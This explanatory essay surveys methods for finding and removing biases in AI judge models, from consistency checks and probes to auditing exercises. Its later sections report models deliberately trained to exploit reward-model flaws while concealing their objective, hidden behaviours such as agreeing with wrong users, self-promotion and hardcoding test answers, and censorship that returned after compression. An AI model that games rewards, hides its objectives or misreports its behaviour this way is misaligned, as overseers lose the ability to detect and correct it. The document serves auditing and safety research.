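Leela Chess Zero plays chess better than any person, but people can still test whether its ratings are consistent. It rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating a board without pawns or castling can't change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same. Among 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Searching eight times as many continuations reduced these failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

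For forecasts, the rules came from probability and common sense. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to one, and rewording a question must not change the answer. The table shows how often GPT-4 broke three of the rules by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told it to consider each question together with its opposite.

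| Rule | Ordinary prompt | Prompt about opposites |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The prompt fixed most of the failures it targeted, but not the others. These models are old, and newer ones may contradict themselves less. Even so, a good result on the contradictions a developer has trained against is weak evidence about the rest.

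Contradictions put a lower limit on a model's error rate. Suppose a judge compares each pair of solutions once in each order, and picks a different solution the second time in 10% of pairs. Exactly one of the two choices is wrong in each of those pairs, so at least 5% of all its choices are wrong. If a judge never contradicts itself, the lower limit is zero, and its actual error rate could be anything.

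A biased judge can easily reach that zero. As with the automated researchers' consistency search, swapping the order of the solutions doesn't expose a judge that always picks the longer one. It also never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because lengths can't form such a circle. A judge that adds a length bonus to each solution's quality score and picks the higher total also passes both tests. A consistency check can find the bias only if it involves a change in length, so the developer has to suspect length first.

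### Looking for features to suspect

Measures of association can suggest what to test. Aka and colleagues proposed using them to study bias without right answers in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021). One such measure is pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

log₂ [P(picked and longer) / (P(picked) × P(longer))]

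In the length example, half of all solutions are the longer of their pair, and half are the student's pick. The student picks the longer one in 62% of pairs, so 31% of all solutions are both. The measure is log₂(0.31/0.25), or 0.31 bits. A developer could calculate the same figure for bullet points, jargon and thousands of individual words, then look at the features with the highest values.

A high value isn't evidence of bias by itself, because the longer solution may be better in 62% of pairs. Rare features can also rank high by chance. A word that appears in only ten solutions, all of which the student picked, gets the maximum of 1 bit and ranks far above length. If 10,000 words each appeared in ten solutions from different pairs and had no effect on the choice, about ten would reach this maximum. The developer should therefore treat the ranking as a list of candidates and test each one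 with edited pairs.

### Comparing one model with others

Another approach compares a model's answers with those of other models. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) uses this comparison to look for behaviour that a provider has built into its model, such as avoiding certain political topics. No neutral standard exists for such topics, so the paper measures only how far one model's answers differ from the others'.

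The researchers put the same questions to eight models and used a separate model to turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A model's score is the average distance between its embeddings and those of the other models' responses to the same question. A language model judge also rated each response for evasiveness and slanted framing, and the researchers compared the target model's rating with the median of its peers' ratings.

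On 100 questions about topics sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1 on its developer's own website had an average distance of 0.056, compared with 0.023 for the others. The same model hosted by Amazon did not stand out. On 100 questions about sensitive topics in the United States, the website version did not differ significantly from its peers, so the gap was not due to a general difference in style. Meta's chatbot stood out on questions about Meta, while the openly released version of its underlying model did not.

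The embedding measure also raised false alarms. On the American topics it flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot, but the judge found nothing unusual in either. Arbabi and Kerschbaum therefore recommend the embeddings for screening and the judge for confirmation. They note that most of their comparison models were Western, and that a different set could give different results.

This method looks for behaviour unique to one model, so it cannot detect a bias that all the models share. Suppose eight judges each pick the padded solution in 62% of comparisons, so none differs from the group. If finetuning then brings one of them down to 50%, it differs from the others by 12 points, and the audit flags it even though it is the only judge without a length bias. This is a serious limitation for learned biases, since models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

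The comparison between the two versions of DeepSeek-R1 is a better guide for checking finetuning. Comparing the student with its earlier version shows which kinds of answer have changed, including any that the developer didn't intend to change, but not whether the changes are improvements.

### Consistency as a training signal

Researchers also use consistency to train models. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, finetuned pretrained models on labels that the models had produced themselves. Their method searches for the set of labels D with the highest value of

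U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

The method calculates P(D) by having the model predict each label from all the others and adding up the log-probabilities. The sum is high when the labels appear to follow a single concept the model has learned. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A. The weight α starts at 50. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps every change that raises U and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape poor solutions.

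The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3 models after finetuning on three sources of labels.

| Task | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to grade-school mathematics | 78.1% (correct) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

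The third row is the closest to the length example, but it can't show whether the method avoids a length bias, because the test answers are majority votes of four human labels and people may favour longer responses too.

The method can only draw out ideas that the model already associates with the task. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

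AISI asks whether this method could correct a model that starts out misaligned, and whether related techniques could distinguish aligned solutions from misaligned ones. For a length-biased student, the question is whether the most consistent set of labels is also unbiased.

One reason for optimism is that accuracy fell only moderately even when all the search's initial labels were wrong. But that test used an ordinary pretrained model, whereas AISI's question concerns a model that is itself misaligned. A better reason is that the method can use the pretrained version of the student, which may not have the length bias if the student learned it from human preference data. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) supports this with a theory in which training for coherence pulls a model towards outputs to which its pretrained version assigns high probability. This would weaken habits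 the student acquired later but preserve a bias from pretraining.

The objective is a reason for pessimism. Suppose the pretrained model can predict labels based on correctness with 84% accuracy and labels based on length with 99% accuracy, and that its stated probabilities match these rates. The average log-probability per label is then −0.44 for correctness and −0.06 for length. Neither set of labels contains a contradiction, so labelling every longer solution as better gets the higher score. The search may never find that set, since it moves in small steps and the prompt describes a different task, but if it does, the objective does not favour leaving it.

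Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that this problem occurs in practice. They tested several related methods, including one that needs less compute and produces labels about as accurate as those of Wen and colleagues. In one task, the methods had to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. Most lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On political statements, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched a statement's political leaning better than its truth, even when the prompt asked about truth. A developer without an answer key would not have noticed either failure.

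The most direct evidence on models that start out misaligned comes from AISI researchers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) planted four kinds of unwanted behaviour in open models and applied seven consistency training methods, though not the one by Wen and colleagues.

| Planted behaviour | Runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | 72% of 160 |
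| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% of 175 |
| Relying on a spurious correlation in restaurant reviews | 50% of 173 |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | 25% of 174 |

The improvements may not come from consistency. Finetuning the models on their own answers, without checking for consistency, also reduced the exploitation of scoring flaws in 70% of runs. Several of the consistency methods made the models more agreeable, but this finetuning did not. Africa and Mani suggest that the consistency methods strengthen behaviour that is already coherent. Agreeing with the user is one simple strategy that works everywhere, while exploiting a scoring flaw takes a different trick each time. A preference for length is more like agreeing with the user in this respect.

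One of the seven methods trains a model on counterfactual pairs. The model first answers a prompt without the misleading cue, then learns to give the same answer when the cue is present. This reduced reliance on the spurious correlation by an average of 13.2 points, but with only 20 runs the result was not statistically significant. The method increased agreement with users' wrong answers by an average of 10 points, probably because the models often gave agreeable answers even without the cue and were then trained to repeat them.

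This method should work better for length bias. Length bias doesn't affect the student's choice between two equally long solutions, so the developer could train the student to keep that choice after either solution is padded. This needs no teacher, but the developer must know which feature to edit. The student might also learn only to ignore that style of padding, so the developer should test it on edits of a different kind.

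The case for consistency training is weak for biases that nobody has identified. It is strongest when a bias arose after pretraining and the developer still has the pretrained model. An experiment could show how much the starting point matters by running Wen and colleagues' method on both a length-biased student and its pretrained version, then measuring b for each resulting model.

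## Telling a removed bias from a hidden one

A student that passes a padding test may have lost its length bias. Finetuning may instead have only suppressed the bias, so that the parameters still encode it but something newly learned keeps it from affecting the answers. Or the student may still show the bias on kinds of input the test doesn't include. The table gives invented figures for three students that all pass the same padding test on mathematics.

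| | Removed | Suppressed | Outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length bias on the mathematics test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length bias on essays, which the test lacks | 0 | 0 | 24 points |
| Length bias on the mathematics test after a little unrelated finetuning | 0 | 18 points | 0 |

A suppressed bias does no harm while the model's parameters stay the same, but it can return when developers change them, which they often do, for example to teach the model a new task or make it cheaper to run. A bias the test doesn't cover can affect users from the start. The same student can have both kinds of bias.

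### A model that refused again after compression

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The model refuses or evades some questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese government. The following month, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had finetuned to answer those questions. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the training used 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics.

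The model's documentation, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, reports that the company checked the removal with more than 1,000 test examples in several languages. Human annotators and language model judges measured how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity also ran mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, on which R1 1776 did about as well as the original model. The company concluded that R1 1776 was fully uncensored and had kept its core reasoning ability.

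Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched for refusals without a fixed list of questions. Their program starts the model's reasoning with a claim to remember a list of forbidden topics, then lets the model continue the list. For each new topic, the model writes six requests and answers them, and the program counts the topic as forbidden if the model refuses at least half the time. The program then uses the forbidden topics as starting points for further searches. On Tulu 3, whose safety training data is public, it found 83% of the topics the model had learned to refuse, compared with 77% for simply asking the model. On DeepSeek-R1, simply asking failed to reveal the topics sensitive to the Chinese government.

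The researchers ran the program on a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 in two numerical formats. The model refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including human rights and the Chinese political system, with 8 bits per parameter, but none of them with 16. Perplexity's online service gave similar refusals. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service was running the 8-bit version, although the company had evaluated the 16-bit one during development. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025. The published scores are for a 671-billion-parameter model, so this finding doesn't contradict them, but it shows that a clean result for one version of a model may not hold for a compressed copy. Arbabi and Kerschbaum likewise found that DeepSeek-R1 behaved differently on different hosts.

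The 8-bit model's refusals looked like DeepSeek's own, which suggests that finetuning had suppressed the old behaviour and rounding brought it back. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the model skipped its reasoning and gave a stock apology. Rager and colleagues had found that DeepSeek-R1 also skipped its reasoning in 96% of its refusals. They don't establish why rounding had this effect, but finetuning may have moved many parameters by less than the gap between neighbouring 8-bit values. If the gap is 0.01 and finetuning moves a parameter from 0.502 to 0.504, both values round to 0.50 and the change disappears.

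Even the 16-bit result covers only refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that outright refusals are relatively rare in DeepSeek's model, which more often leaves out material on subjects such as civic rights, sometimes after mentioning it in its reasoning. Finetuning could end the refusals but leave these omissions, which a count of refusals would miss. Perplexity's check for sanitised answers might catch them.

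### Probing for the old feature

Some tests look for a suppressed bias inside the student model. One such test uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a feature from the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. For length bias, the probe would predict which of two solutions is longer. High accuracy on new pairs shows that the student represents length, but not that length affects its choices.

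A small extension of the linear student shows how the two can come apart. Suppose that its length weight of 0.4 is the product of two numbers, u and v. The first measures how strongly the student represents the difference in length, and the second how strongly its choice depends on that representation. They start at u = 1 and v = 0.4. Finetuning on an unbiased teacher's labels pushes the product towards zero. In small steps, gradient descent changes u in proportion to v and v in proportion to u, which keeps

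u² − v² = 1 − 0.16 = 0.84

Training therefore ends with v at zero and u at √0.84, or about 0.92. Length no longer affects the student's choices, but 92% of the representation remains and a probe can detect it.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found a real case of hidden bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Earlier researchers had debiased such embeddings so that a word like "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he". But words that had been biased towards the same gender still clustered together, and a classifier could still predict which gender each word had been biased towards.

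For length, a positive result is almost inevitable, because a capable judge has to represent length to follow an instruction such as "prefer answers under a page". A model that never had a length bias would probably give the same result. The developer therefore needs to compare the student with such a model, ideally the student's own pretrained version finetuned in the same way but without the biased preference data.

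Probes can also give false positives because of overfitting. If the activations consist of 4,000 numbers and the developer has 1,000 labelled pairs, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so the developer should score the probe on pairs it wasn't trained on. A probe can also pick up a related feature, such as the number of steps in a solution. A negative result is also weak evidence of removal, because the student may represent the feature in another layer or in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

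### Relearning the bias

A relearning test measures how quickly the bias comes back. The developer trains a copy of the student on a few examples that show the bias, such as pairs in which the label is always the longer solution, and counts the steps until the bias reaches a chosen level. The developer then does the same with a model that never had the bias. If the student reaches that level in far fewer steps, finetuning has probably left part of the bias in place.

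The table applies this to the two-number model. All three models start with v at zero, so none shows any length bias. The training pushes the length weight back towards 0.4 with a step size of 0.1.

| Model | u at the start | Steps until the length weight reaches 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student after its bias was corrected | 0.92 | 8 |
| Fresh model that barely represents length | 0.10 | 64 |
| Fresh model that represents length as well as the student does | 0.92 | 8 |

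The student relearns the bias eight times as fast as the fresh model that barely represents length, but no faster than the fresh model that already represents it. By the second comparison, nothing specific to the old bias remains. That comparison is more realistic for length, because there are many reasons for a language model to represent it. The test should be more informative about an arbitrary planted trigger, because there is no reason for a fresh model to represent that trigger specially.

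A student that has already trained as a judge may learn any new preference faster than a fresh model, which would look like a leftover bias. To check for this, the developer can teach both models an unrelated preference, such as preferring solutions with more commas. If the student also learns the comma preference eight times as fast, its speed at learning to prefer longer solutions isn't evidence of a hidden length bias. The test can also miss a suppressed bias if whatever suppresses it resists the new training.

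A bias that returns without any examples of it, as in some runs of the fifteen-behaviour experiment, is stronger evidence of suppression.

### Comparing activations before and after finetuning

Unlike probes and relearning tests, comparing a model's activations before and after finetuning doesn't require the developer to name the bias, at least in principle. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions of a model on 10,000 texts unrelated to the finetuning. For each of the first five tokens (the pieces a model divides text into), they averaged the difference in activations across the texts. They then looked up which words the model associated with each average difference. They also added these averages to the activations while the model was writing, to see how the text changed.

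For a model finetuned on false facts about baking cakes, the associated words included "culinary", and the altered model mentioned cakes in answers to unrelated questions. The researchers gave such results to an investigator agent, a language model that forms hypotheses and can test them by questioning both versions. With five questions, the agent identified at least the general subject of the finetuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent with 50 questions but no activation results did so for only 39%.

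The traces seem to arise because the finetuning examples all share a subject, so the model can predict them better by keeping that subject active all the time. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer identify the subject reliably. The kind of broad training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

A length bias learned from large and varied preference data would probably be just as hard to find. Also, the difference between the student before and after its corrective finetuning would mostly reflect the subject of that finetuning, so a developer who found words about judging and length could mistake traces of the correction for traces of the bias.

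How a model acquired a behaviour affects whether internal tests can find it, even when the behaviour is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 small models, each to show one of three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food. They tried to make models with the same habit show it equally often. One of their tests used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating such a model's answers.

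Any bias a student picks up from its teacher may therefore be especially hard to find. The imitating models had different base models from their teachers, so choosing a teacher from another family would not avoid the problem. The researchers suggest that an imitator learns the habit from the teacher's ordinary style of answering, without the unnatural data that leave obvious traces. Szablewski and colleagues also found that mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a habit. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the habit harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

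Detection rates like these determine how much a negative result is worth. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a bias remains, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test detects a share d of the biases that are present, the chance that one remains after a negative result is

(1 − d) / (2 − d)

This is 8% at a detection rate of 91%, 37% at 41.1%, and 46% at 16.3%, which is barely below the starting point.

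### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, one team plants a behaviour in a model and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. The best-known target is a model that Anthropic researchers trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it does so. Three of four human teams found its objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as favouring answers that recommend films or give numbers with needless decimal places. They then trained it to prefer responses that applied many of these biases, but left five out. The model began to exploit those five more often too. A test limited to the biases in the preference training would therefore have missed some of what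 the model learned.

Finally, they trained the model to resist questions about its objective. After that it almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the objective, but it went on exploiting the biases. When asked about its film recommendations, it described them as valuable suggestions for anyone interested in the subject. A student's account of its biases is therefore poor evidence that they have gone.

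Two indirect methods that had revealed some information in the original exercise failed on the replicated model. One has the model write the user's next message, and the other has it complete a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely. The researchers had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active where the model applied several quite different biases and on the documents that described them.

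However, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues already knew what the biases were when they found this feature, which they did by examining the strongest features on prompts from the model's preference training. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its activity alone doesn't indicate a bias. No independent team tried to find the objective, so we don't know whether the feature would have helped one.

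*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on a larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly promoting itself. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
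|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and a helper model that writes varied passages for the target to complete | 58.0% |
| Conversation and a helper model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation and an internal change meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The change meant to increase honesty made things worse because it often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads. An investigation can also count as successful when nine of its ten guesses are wrong, but a developer who didn't already know the answer would have to check all ten.

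Success also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged across the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, models that had learned from demonstrations and then had stronger training against confessing. A natural length bias also comes from examples, so the results for demonstrations are more relevant to it, although a judge with such a bias usually hasn't been trained to conceal it.

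Internal tools sometimes gave useful clues. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In one model with this behaviour, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to regulation, and the agent then asked about it. In another case, the features pointed to programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions and missed that the model was hardcoding the answers to tests.

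### When the test inputs don't bring out the bias

A behaviour can be obvious on the right inputs and absent from many ordinary ones. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, studied a version of Google's Gemma 2 that other researchers had finetuned to assume that its user is a woman. The assumption appeared when they asked what to wear to a wedding. They then used two methods to search for differences between this model's answers and the original's on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and neither method found the assumption.

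A follow-up analysis explains why. A language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal an assumption about gender. Suppose the finetuned model had treated the user as a woman in 30% of its answers to those 57 prompts, and the original model had done so in 5%. The difference over the whole set would then have been only 0.057 × 25, or about 1.4 percentage points.

Even the selected prompts didn't reveal the bias. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt from each model. Both models assumed the user was female less than 7% of the time, and they didn't differ significantly. A larger search, which picked 513 suitable prompts from almost 20,000, gave the same result. The judges that scored the answers were also unreliable. One classified nearly identical advice about modest dress, "especially for women", as an assumption about the user in one answer and as neutral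 in another.

This kind of failure limits what any clean test can establish. If 1,000 randomly chosen inputs show no sign of a bias, the developer can be 95% confident that it appears on fewer than about 0.3% of inputs of that kind. A service that handles a million such inputs a day could still show the bias up to 3,000 times a day. This limit applies only to the kind of input tested, and only if the developer would recognise the bias.

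A test of a length-biased judge should include both close calls and the kinds of answer the judge will compare in use. Counterfactual pairs help because the developer can create them for any subject, but the developer still has to think of the subject.

### Searching for a bias that nobody has named

Most of these tests require a hypothesis about the bias. A probe needs labels for the suspected feature, a relearning test needs examples of the bias, and a targeted set of prompts needs a guess about when the bias appears. Rager and colleagues' search for forbidden topics requires less because it can find topics that nobody listed, but it relies on the bias taking the form of refusals.

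The methods that Kempf and colleagues compared can find differences that nobody suggested in advance. In one of them, a language model describes how two models' answers to each prompt differ, a program groups similar descriptions, and a judge tests the resulting hypotheses on new prompts. When the researchers applied this method to a Qwen model finetuned on risky financial advice, they found that the answers had also become much shorter. They then measured the average length and confirmed that it had fallen from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. The method can therefore detect an unexpected change in length if the change is common enough.

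Comparing the student with its earlier version reveals only what finetuning changed. An unknown bias that both versions have to the same degree won't show up. To detect it, the developer needs a reference model without the bias, but can't confirm that a model lacks it without knowing what the bias is. Comparing several unrelated models helps, but not with a bias they all share.

The developer can at least estimate how thorough a search is by planting several known biases in copies of the student, putting the copies through the same corrective finetuning, confirming which biases remain, and asking investigators to find them. If they find four out of ten, then finding no bias in the real student is only weak evidence that none remains. The detection rate for natural biases could be even lower, since planted ones may be easier to find.

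Another way is to have two teams search the real student separately. Suppose one team finds six biases and the other finds five, with three on both lists. If the teams work independently and every bias is equally easy to find, the estimated total is

6 × 5 / 3 = 10

The teams have found eight different biases between them, so about two remain. In practice, some biases will be harder for both teams to find. The two lists will then overlap more than they would if all the biases were equally easy to find, and the estimate will be too low.
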